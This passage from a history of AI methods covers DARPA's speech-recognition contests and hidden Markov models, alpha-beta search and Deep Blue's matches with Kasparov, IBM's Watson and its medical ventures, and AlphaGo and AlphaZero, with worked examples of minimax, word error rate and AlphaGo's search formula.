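BBN's experiments suggest why the rules did badly. Its researchers had also written rules for variant pronunciations, which gave each word about two pronunciations on average. To their surprise, BYBLOS did better with only one per word. Each extra pronunciation made a word easier to confuse with others, and the system already captured the variation more finely by modelling each sound separately for different neighbouring sounds. At BBN's suggestion, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from SPHINX, and its performance "improved dramatically".

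Hand-written grammars were also too strict. BBN found that people who knew the naval task, and used only its vocabulary, often made up sentences that the grammar did not allow. It therefore built a statistical grammar that treated unusual sentences as unlikely but never impossible. On new sentences, BYBLOS got 10% of words wrong with this grammar and 22% with the list of permitted word pairs. BBN still used some knowledge of the subject, because it had too little text to count how often each ship's name occurred. The researchers grouped the names and assumed every ship was equally likely.

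### The common task method

Allen Sears, the DARPA manager who proposed the contests in 1985, had a small budget and wanted to see quickly what it was buying. Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, developed the idea into what became known as the common task method. The teams share the same training data, the organisers keep the test data back until the contest, one score ranks the results, and every team explains how its system works. The winner was to receive the grant. The requirement to explain the systems addressed Pierce's complaint that speech research produced no "simple, clear, sure knowledge".

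The usual score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "show all ships in the gulf" and the program writes "show ships in a gulf now", it has missed "all", changed "the" to "a" and added "now". That is three errors in six words, or 50%.

Even this simple score needed detailed rules. Under Pallett's instructions for March 1987, "Hong Kong" was one word and "Bering Strait" was two. Teams could still use their own scoring software. The test was not entirely secret, because both teams had the full list of sentences from which Pallett had drawn it, and some of their grammars covered those sentences. Pallett also warned that researchers who used the same test recordings to compare many versions of a system would in effect be training on the test. BBN later dealt with this by using the October 1987 test for practice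 and taking its May 1988 results from new recordings.

Benchmarks were older than the contests. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems traces them to the late 1950s, and describes them as dormant in the 1970s and popular again from the late 1980s. But few speech researchers had used them. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) recalls that evaluation was not an established practice when Church was a student in the late 1970s. One researcher complained that the new evaluations were like being back in first grade. In 1991, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) described objective performance evaluation as a central feature of DARPA's language programmes.

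In Kuhn's terms, this was a change in the standard of success, and DARPA, an outside funder, imposed it. A phonetician might reasonably want a speech recogniser to embody a correct account of how people speak. Under the new standard, such an account mattered only as far as it reduced errors.

### "Dumb engineering"

The winning method, hidden Markov models, was about twenty years old. Leonard Baum and other mathematicians worked out the theory in the 1960s, and in the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM applied it to speech. Harpy's network drew partly on Baker's system. So rules had never completely dominated speech recognition, and rule-based and statistical methods had developed side by side for more than a decade.

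John Makhoul, one of the leaders of BBN's team, remembers that theoretically minded linguists dismissed the models as "dumb engineering". They had a point, because the models are wrong about speech. For instance, they assume that the sound at each step depends only on the current state, whereas each part of a real utterance sounds like the part just before it. Makhoul and others also attribute the long neglect of the models to a shortage of the recordings and computing power needed to estimate thousands of probabilities reliably.

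BBN's experience supports this explanation. BBN first wrote BYBLOS in Lisp on Symbolics workstations, where some experiments would have taken longer than the machines usually ran before breaking down. In early 1988, the team rewrote it in C for Sun workstations, and it ran about ten times faster. This let them try many more settings and add measurements of how the sound was changing. Errors fell by half without any change in the basic method.

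### From hidden Markov models to neural networks

Researchers first used neural networks as one component of a speech recogniser. *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems* describes how a team at the research institute SRI added a network to a recogniser based on hidden Markov models, making it more accurate and less complex. Around 2010, researchers began to replace the part that scored sounds with much deeper networks, which reduced errors sharply. They kept the hidden states and the separate language model for several more years.

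Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model and trained one network to turn sound into text. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio. In 2025, some of the most accurate systems, such as Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, connected a network that processes sound to a large language model, and developers are still building on this design in 2026. The language model supplies far more knowledge of English than BBN's word pairs did, so Pierce was partly right about what a general typewriter would need.

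Several parts of the older approach to speech recognition have outlived the hidden Markov model. Many recognisers still use beam search to choose among possible transcripts, and researchers still rank recognisers by word error rate. This score has become less informative as systems have improved, because it counts every word equally. Interactive AI Magazine notes that a voice assistant with a 15% error rate can serve its users well if the mistakes are trivial or later software corrects them, whereas a single error in a doctor's dictation may get the name of the drug wrong.

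## Deep Blue: chess by large-scale search

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Its method, large-scale search, is older than expert systems, though popular histories often misleadingly present the win as the triumph of computing power that came after them. Deep Blue also contained a great deal of knowledge from human players.

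### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by the mathematician Claude Shannon, set out the method. In principle, a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work back to the best first move. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ such lines, so a machine that checked a million a second would need over 10⁹⁰ years. A practical program has to stop searching early and estimate who is ahead.

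A chess program evaluates positions with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a score. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total.

The program then assumes that both players will choose well. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, making nine final positions. Black picks the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move. This procedure is called minimax because the program takes the maximum score on its own turns and the minimum on its opponent's. For longer lines, it starts from the final positions and works back one half-move (a single player's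 turn) at a time.

Minimax takes a lot of computation. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per chess position, so looking four half-moves ahead means evaluating about 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or 1.5 million, resulting positions.

Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work by skipping lines that can't affect the choice. Suppose the program has scored White's first move in Shannon's example at +1. It starts on the second move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7, which is worse than +1. If the first reply it checks for the third move scores −6, it can skip two more. The program then chooses the same move after evaluating five positions instead of nine.

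In a deeper search, the program keeps track of two numbers. Alpha is the best score White is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a position as soon as it finds that the position's score must be alpha or lower, or beta or higher.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves, and it is greatest if the best move always comes first. In that case, the program has to establish two things about the final score:

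- **White can get at least this much.** The program needs one good move at each of White's turns and all 35 replies at each of Black's. Over four half-moves, that makes 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions.
- **Black can stop White getting more.** The program needs all of White's moves but only one good reply to each, which makes another 1,225.

The best line of play belongs to both groups, so the total is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449 evaluations, about one six-hundredth of the full search. With perfect move ordering, looking eight half-moves ahead takes about 3 million evaluations, twice as many as a full search of four half-moves.

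Nobody can order the moves perfectly without already knowing the answer, but *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* reports that real chess programs come close. They try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move. They also search one half-move deep, then two, then three, using each round to order the moves for the next. Unlike Harpy's beam search, alpha-beta pruning always gives the same result as the full search.

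Stopping at a fixed depth causes errors of its own. If the last half-move is a queen capturing a queen, the player who made it appears to be winning easily, although the opponent is about to recapture. Programs therefore keep searching captures until the position is quiet. They can still suffer from the "horizon effect". Marsland gives a position in which Black is bound to lose a queen but can delay the loss by giving up four pawns, one after another. After eight half-moves, the loss is still beyond the depth of the search, so the program scores the line as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen.

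### Search before and alongside expert systems

Shannon first presented his paper in March 1949. Alan Turing had designed a chess program two years earlier and tested it with pencil and paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had a checkers program that searched ahead and also learned, by playing against a copy of itself and adjusting the weights in its evaluation function. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than its author. He later described full use of alpha-beta pruning in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, though the program still couldn't beat checkers masters.

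So one program combined search with learning from experience more than ten years before MYCIN. This is strong evidence that AI did not move from rules to search to learning.

Chess programmers later changed the kind of search they used. Shannon had distinguished a Type A program, which considers every move to a fixed depth, from a Type B program, which follows only promising moves but follows them further. He thought Type B was better, and cited an experiment in which a chess master considered only 44 positions when choosing a move. Most programmers agreed with him until the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made Type A programs stronger, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Type B programs were prone to discarding crucial moves.

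Belle, a special-purpose chess machine from Bell Labs, won the computer world championship in 1980, the year Digital began using XCON regularly. *Computer Chess and Search* calls Belle's win perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search could more than make up for missing knowledge, and says AI researchers were slow to accept the idea. Builders of expert systems believed roughly the opposite, and both groups were doing well at the time on different problems. The change within chess was closer to Kuhn's normal science than to a revolution, because programmers judged both types of program by the games they won.

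Chess programs also ran on unusually powerful computers. In *Robot* (1998), Moravec estimates that the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly changed from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought more and cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Chess was the main visible exception because its prestige attracted large computer companies.

### Inside Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell built chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University before joining IBM. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), Hsu recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster.

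The 1997 version of Deep Blue used 30 IBM computers, each with 16 chips that Hsu had designed for chess. One computer searched the first few half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the others. They searched a little further and left the last few half-moves to the 480 chips, which generated moves, ran alpha-beta and evaluated positions. In the usual three minutes per move, the machine searched about 12 half-moves ahead.

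Deep Blue searched a move more deeply when it was much better than the alternatives, because an error about that move would make the score of the whole line wrong. Regan describes these "singular extensions" in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. They gave a mainly Type A program some of the selectivity Shannon had wanted.

By this time, the designers cared more about the chess knowledge built into each chip than about its speed. They tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added others for positions that computers were known to play badly. The finished evaluation function had about 8,000 features, covering things like king safety and pawn structure, and the team set most of the weights by hand. To save time, a chip first made a quick estimate of the score and skipped the slower parts of the evaluation if the estimate was far outside the range between alpha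 and beta.

Grandmasters helped set the weights. Joel Benjamin worked on the machine full time from August 1996, and several others, including Miguel Illescas, played against it. Gerald Tesauro, whose neural-network program played backgammon about as well as the best humans, also helped with the tuning. As with XCON, the experts improved the program largely by correcting its mistakes.

Deep Blue also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which grandmasters had checked, and statistics from about 700,000 master games. For positions with five or fewer pieces, it could look up the correct result in a table.

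Shannon had complained that his method relied too much on "brute force", and the phrase describes Deep Blue's search fairly well. But the search could only choose between positions scored by the evaluation function, which people who knew chess had built. IBM doubled the machine's speed between the two matches with Kasparov, but its designers said before the second match that they had worked more on knowledge than on search. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the biggest improvement was in the evaluation. Nobody published a test that separated the effect of the added speed from that of the added knowledge.

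### The matches with Kasparov

| Match | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, February 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | Draw | Draw | Kasparov | Kasparov | Kasparov, 4–2 |
| New York, May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | Draw | Draw | Draw | Deep Blue | Deep Blue, 3½–2½ |

The second game in New York upset Kasparov most. Deep Blue played a quiet bishop move that kept his pieces shut in, instead of a queen move that would have won material. He thought only the best human players could have found the bishop move, and suggested that a person might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat attributed the choice to a search of about 15 minutes, during which the queen move's score fell as the machine looked further ahead.

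Kasparov then resigned in a position he could have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king indefinitely. He missed the drawing line, which was also slightly too deep for Deep Blue to find.

In the last game of the match, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move. Deep Blue replied with a knight sacrifice from its opening book, and Kasparov resigned within an hour, after 19 moves. Deep Blue's win in the deciding game therefore depended more on stored human knowledge than on search.

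Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played better overall but wasted his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other leading grandmasters. In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (1997), Levy placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players. IBM did not agree to a rematch, so the question remained open.

### Was the result on trend?

Elo ratings estimate chess players' strength from their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Kasparov was rated about 2820 before the 1997 match, and Deep Blue scored 58% against him, which corresponds to a rating about 60 points higher, or 2880. Six games are too few for a precise estimate. If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game, the match would have finished 3–3 and the estimate would have been 2820.

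Even so, any rating in that range is close to the earlier trend. Moravec's chart shows chess machines' ratings rising steadily from about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He attributes the rise to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of lines that machines could explore. In 1986, David Levy, a chess master who had won a famous bet against computers, extrapolated from the ratings for 1967 to 1985 and estimated that a machine would reach world champion level in 1994, according to an online post by Whitley (1993). Deep Blue was three years late by that estimate. Most computer chess specialists still didn't expect it to win in 1997, perhaps because Kasparov had won so convincingly the year before.

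Programs on ordinary computers took longer to reach the top human level. A Swedish association rated programs by playing them against each other on standard machines. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that the best program on the Swedish list passed the highest human rating in 2006, though the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable. Deep Blue was never on the list, but IBM's special chips had apparently given it a lead of about nine years over ordinary computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no sudden jump in the Swedish ratings worth ten years or more of normal progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years and came partly from new hardware.

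### Did the win teach anything about intelligence?

Many AI researchers had lost interest in chess by the late 1980s. *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (DeCoste, 1997), written shortly before the second match, summarises their objections. Roger Schank had argued that AI should look for methods that still work as problems become more complicated, and a game that computers could play well by brute force might be too simple to require them. Deep Blue's hand-tuned knowledge was useful only for chess. IBM had also published so little about the machine that outsiders couldn't tell which parts mattered.

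Schaeffer and Plaat, who also worked on game-playing programs, called the win a milestone but considered it minor compared with the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve. They wrote that Deep Blue's designers had created an "illusion of intelligence".

DeCoste replied that the machine gave researchers a baseline, so anyone who proposed a more elaborate method could now be asked to show that it did better than plain search. He also thought that speed was part of what people mean by intelligence, since IQ tests have time limits. And a contest with a clear result gave useful feedback, as the evaluations of medical expert systems had done. But he doubted that brute force would be enough to beat Kasparov, and expected that programs would need to learn more of their knowledge. Deep Blue soon beat Kasparov, though DeCoste proved right about learning.

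The two sides wanted different things from chess. Regan describes how computer chess began as a way to understand the human mind and became a contest to get the most out of computers. Deep Blue succeeded in that contest but contributed little to understanding the mind, because people don't choose moves by examining billions of positions. Shannon had predicted that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking, and most of the critics narrowed it.

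Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future* (2022) calls the match a "high-water mark" for hand-crafted AI, which neural networks would soon eclipse. That description fits the evaluation function but not the search. Some researchers had already moved to the board game Go, which has so many possible moves that brute-force search seemed unable to master it.

### Modern chess engines

Today's chess programs, or "engines", run on ordinary computers and phones. Most of the strongest still use alpha-beta, deepen the search one half-move at a time and follow captures until the position is quiet, but they search much more selectively than Deep Blue did. Regan credits much of their improvement to techniques such as late move reductions, in which the engine searches the first few moves on its ordered list to full depth and the rest less deeply. This gives up alpha-beta's guarantee that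 the result will match that of a full search, but the engine gains more from the extra depth than it loses from occasional mistakes.

Chess engines have largely dropped hand-written evaluation. In 2020, the developers of Stockfish, a free engine, added a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. Its main inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of them, so the engine updates its previous calculation instead of starting again, and an ordinary processor can still evaluate millions of positions a second. The developers trained the network on positions that engines had already scored by searching. At first they kept the hand-written formula for very one-sided positions, but they had removed it by early 2024.

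Stockfish has won most of the main engine championships since 2020. Its best-known rival, Leela Chess Zero, follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, using a much larger network than Stockfish and searching far fewer positions. AI Impacts gives the top engine's rating in July 2020 as 3558, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If the two scales matched, the engine would score about 98% against Carlsen at his best. Grandmasters now use engines to prepare, which probably explains some of the strength behind the best human ratings.

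## Watson and AlphaGo: systems that combined methods

A chess engine that joins alpha-beta search to a neural network is a hybrid system, meaning one that combines methods from different traditions. Two other hybrids became famous by beating human champions in public. IBM's Watson won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM spent a decade trying to make a medical product out of it and then sold the business. AlphaGo, developed by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. DeepMind later removed parts of AlphaGo, and the simpler versions played better.

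### How Watson answered a clue

IBM chose the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because it wanted a challenge that would attract as much attention as Deep Blue and be closer to its customers' needs. The host reads a clue on almost any subject, and the first of three players to press a buzzer may respond. Wrong answers reduce a player's winnings, so players have to judge how likely they are to be right. Watson had about three seconds per clue and no internet connection. It relied on a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, literary works and databases.

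*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) uses this clue as an example: "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." Watson started by analysing the sentence with several programs, some of them based on hand-written rules. These programs worked out its grammar and looked for the word that the answer would replace ("he" in this clue), the type of answer wanted, and relations between the things mentioned.

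Watson then ran several searches of its collection and pulled names and titles out of the results, which produced several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250. If the right answer was not among the candidates, no later step could recover it. A few quick checks cut the list to about 100.

For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for supporting passages. One passage it found for this clue reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another measured the longest matching sequence, such as the date. Both gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third compared the grammatical structure of the two sentences. The correct answer was the person who received the pardon, so Nixon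 scored well and Ford did not. Other scorers checked facts about time and place. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the main candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

The last step combined the scores. IBM ran Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers and trained a model to weight each score. The model gave each candidate answer a confidence, its estimated probability of being right. One test clue called for the country that shares Chile's longest land border. Bolivia scored well for popularity because the news had often reported a border dispute, but Argentina did better on geography, supporting passages and source reliability, so Watson chose Argentina. The weights came from training, so nobody had to write a rule about when geography should outweigh popularity.

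Watson pressed the buzzer if its confidence was high enough, given the state of the game. Good confidence estimates can raise a player's accuracy on the clues it attempts, even if it knows no more than before. A system that would get 40 clues in 100 right is 40% accurate if it answers them all. If it could tell perfectly which of its answers were right and attempted only its best 50, it would get 40 of those 50 right, or 80%.

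### What IBM measured

IBM's team judged nearly every change to Watson by its effect on the whole system, using clues the researchers had never looked at. The team was applying the evaluation method of the DARPA speech contests within a single company.

| Player | Clues attempted | Attempted clues answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's previous question-answering system | 100% | 13% |
| The same system, on its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
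| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* champions | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not directly comparable, because a person can answer only after winning the race to the buzzer. Watson also needed a great deal of hardware to compete. A single processor took up to two hours per clue, so IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

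*Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers chose what to work on. Before building a component, they estimated how many more clues Watson would get right if the component worked perfectly. For example, when a clue contained both "his" and "her", Watson could not always tell which pronoun referred to the answer. The team found that such clues were very rare and moved on.

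The researchers also tested Watson with and without its 50 evidence scorers. On 3,508 unseen clues, it got 71.1% right with them and 50.0% without any of them. Removing any single scorer changed the result by less than one percentage point. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge, in which no single cable is essential.

Watson won the televised match with $77,147, according to PBS (2011), while Jennings finished with $24,000 and Brad Rutter, another champion, with $21,600. The organisers had left out clues that relied on pictures, sound or spoken instructions from the host. A match also depends on betting and buzzer speed. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that a few games could not measure how well a system answered questions, so Watson's results on thousands of test clues are better evidence of its ability than the win.

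### Watson in medicine

David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, told MDNews (2011) that transforming health care was not its original purpose. But by the time of the match, IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins ‘Jeopardy!’ finale* (2011).

In 2012, the MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM on a program to recommend treatments for leukaemia. A University of Texas audit later put the cost at about $62 million. The hospital stopped the project in 2016 without using the program to treat patients. It had meanwhile adopted a new electronic records system, which nobody had connected to the program. IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, relied on the treatment preferences of specialists at one New York hospital, who had trained it largely on a small number of invented patients. In 2018, the medical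 news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by the product. IBM sold its health data and software to an investment firm in 2022.

Many expert systems had failed for similar reasons, but the model that weighed Watson's evidence also had far less to learn from in cancer treatment than in the quiz. The quiz supplied an almost unlimited number of questions with agreed answers, and IBM used more than 14,000 of them in a full training run. Cancer specialists often disagree about the best treatment, as the judges of MYCIN's prescriptions did, and the result of a treatment may take years to appear.

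Watson could also be used outside *Jeopardy!*. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University spent a few weeks adapting it to a government-run contest with simpler factual questions, though these also had answer keys. Its accuracy rose from about 35% to over 60%, while two systems designed for that contest scored below 50%.

### AlphaGo's two networks

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last longer. Judging who was ahead was a bigger obstacle for programs. *Jeopardy!* researchers could look things up, but *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that nobody found good rules of thumb for scoring Go positions, so programs had to learn to score them from games.

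From 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, they played many quick, partly random games from it to the end, called rollouts, and counted the wins. They spent more time on moves that had done well so far. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) added to tree search two neural networks of a kind developed for recognising images. The policy network gives a probability for every legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves strong players made in about 30 million positions from games on an online server. It predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous program.

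A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This method is called self-play, and Samuel's checkers program had used a form of it in the 1950s. The retrained copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network predicts the winner from a board position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it tended to memorise them because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team solved this by training the network on one position from each of millions of games that the policy network played against itself.

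### One step of the search

AlphaGo's search consisted of thousands of simulations. Each started from the current position and followed promising moves until it reached the edge of what the program had already explored. AlphaGo then evaluated the new position with both the value network and a rollout, and averaged the two results. It used this average to update its record of every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move that the simulations had tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the best average, because a high average may come from a few lucky simulations.

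The program chose which move to follow by giving each one a score:

score = Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. P is the probability the policy network gave the move, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, and N is the total of n for all moves in the position. Suppose N is 100 and results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

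| Move | Q | P | n | Second part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 × 10 / 61 = 0.02 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.4 × 10 / 31 = 0.13 | 0.61 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far, because the policy network gives B a higher probability and the search has visited it only half as often. The second part of the formula shrinks as a move gets more visits, so if B's average stayed at 0.48, A's score would overtake B's after about 50 more simulations. If B's average rose instead, the search would keep choosing it. AlphaGo measured results from −1 to 1 and multiplied the second part by 5, so it explored more widely than this example suggests.

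AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, trained only on human games, than with the stronger copy that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, whereas the stronger copy concentrated on one.

### How strong AlphaGo was, and why

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a formal match. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a head start, which experts had thought was at least ten years away. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul the following March. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities until its 37th move in the second game convinced him it was creative.

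DeepMind measured each part's contribution by removing it. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, for versions running on one machine:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| With a much simpler move predictor instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1,517 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program tested | 1,929 |

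Removing any one part lowered AlphaGo's rating by at least 470 Elo points, enough that it would lose about 15 of every 16 games against an opponent it had previously matched. Watson's performance hardly changed when IBM removed a scorer. Many of Watson's scorers overlapped, whereas AlphaGo had a few parts with distinct jobs: the policy network narrowed the search, and the value network and rollouts evaluated the positions it reached.

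### Dropping the human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without any human games. It used one network to produce both move probabilities and a prediction of the winner, and it used no rollouts. It started with random weights and played randomly at first.

The training method depended on the fact that search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this quantity, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

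(z − v)² − Σ π log p

In the first part, z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the second part, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability that the network gave that move. This part is large if most of the search went to a move that the network had given a low probability. The full formula also includes a small penalty for large weights. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to copy.

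AlphaZero, announced two months later, applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

| Program | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
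| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, a champion program | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

The AlphaZero results come from *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The system's training times look short because it used so much hardware. It generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Nine hours on that many chips is equivalent to more than five years on one.

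AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish at chess was smaller than it looks from the number of wins alone. Counting each draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57% in their second match, a lead of about 50 rating points. In DeepMind's first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, but Stockfish had little memory and had to spend exactly one minute on each move. The second match used the hardware of the engine championship and a normal clock. Stockfish had a hand-written evaluation function in both matches.

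AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the earlier AlphaGo does not show how much the human games mattered, because DeepMind had also improved the network. In DeepMind's tests, a better arrangement of layers added more than 600 rating points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and used hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero was about 330 points stronger.

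In another test, DeepMind trained the smaller network on human games alone. This version was better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day, even though the self-taught version was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded from these results that programs using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, could do much better than those relying on human expertise. That conclusion is well supported for Go, but in other subjects a program may have no easy way to practise.

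Search remained essential in AlphaGo Zero, which had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144, but it was far below the best human players.

### The human knowledge that remained

Both programs had the exact rules of their games, which they needed to simulate moves and to tell who had won. DeepMind's engineers also arranged the input as a grid matching the board. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero could not do this, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. Its engineers did limit the length of chess and shogi games and adjust its random exploration to the usual number of legal moves.

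The largest human contribution to AlphaGo Zero was its method. Its network followed the best image-recognition designs of the time, and its tree search came from earlier Go programs. It had no examples of good play, but it was built on decades of research on learning and search.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go players study, and later played some previously unknown ones more often. Beginners learn early about "ladders", in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

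### Why the two hybrids developed differently

Watson combined many specialised components that people had to write, and its code ran to more than 500,000 lines. By 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues found that progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected only a few clues. More processors let Watson answer faster and let the team run more experiments, but people still had to write each new component for scoring candidate answers.

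AlphaGo combined two general methods, tree search and neural networks. More computing power improved both, because the program could run more simulations per move and produce more games to learn from in training. In 2016, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. From AlphaGo Zero onwards, each method also improved the other. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

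Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A program can play millions of games of Go, and the rules settle who won each one. Nobody can simulate a cancer patient as accurately as a game of Go, so IBM could not have fixed Watson's medical problems by copying AlphaGo's design.

Neither system fits the idea of one paradigm replacing another. Watson used rules for some tasks and learned weights for others. AlphaGo came closer to a break, because its successors eliminated the hand-designed features that earlier Go programs had used. But Go programmers still judged programs by the games they won, and tree search, the method AlphaGo extended, was not in crisis. It had recently brought programs to strong amateur level and had spread to planning and scheduling. It remained central to AlphaZero, and researchers have since combined it with language models.

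## Convolutional networks: from LeNet to AlexNet

AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an entire image or, in AlphaGo's case, across the board. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, but few computer vision specialists used the method for the next twenty years. In 2012, AlexNet, a much larger convolutional network, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field switched to neural networks within a year or two. Of the cases so far, this comes closest to one method replacing another, although convolutional networks were older than most of the methods they beat.

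### The perceptron and its critics

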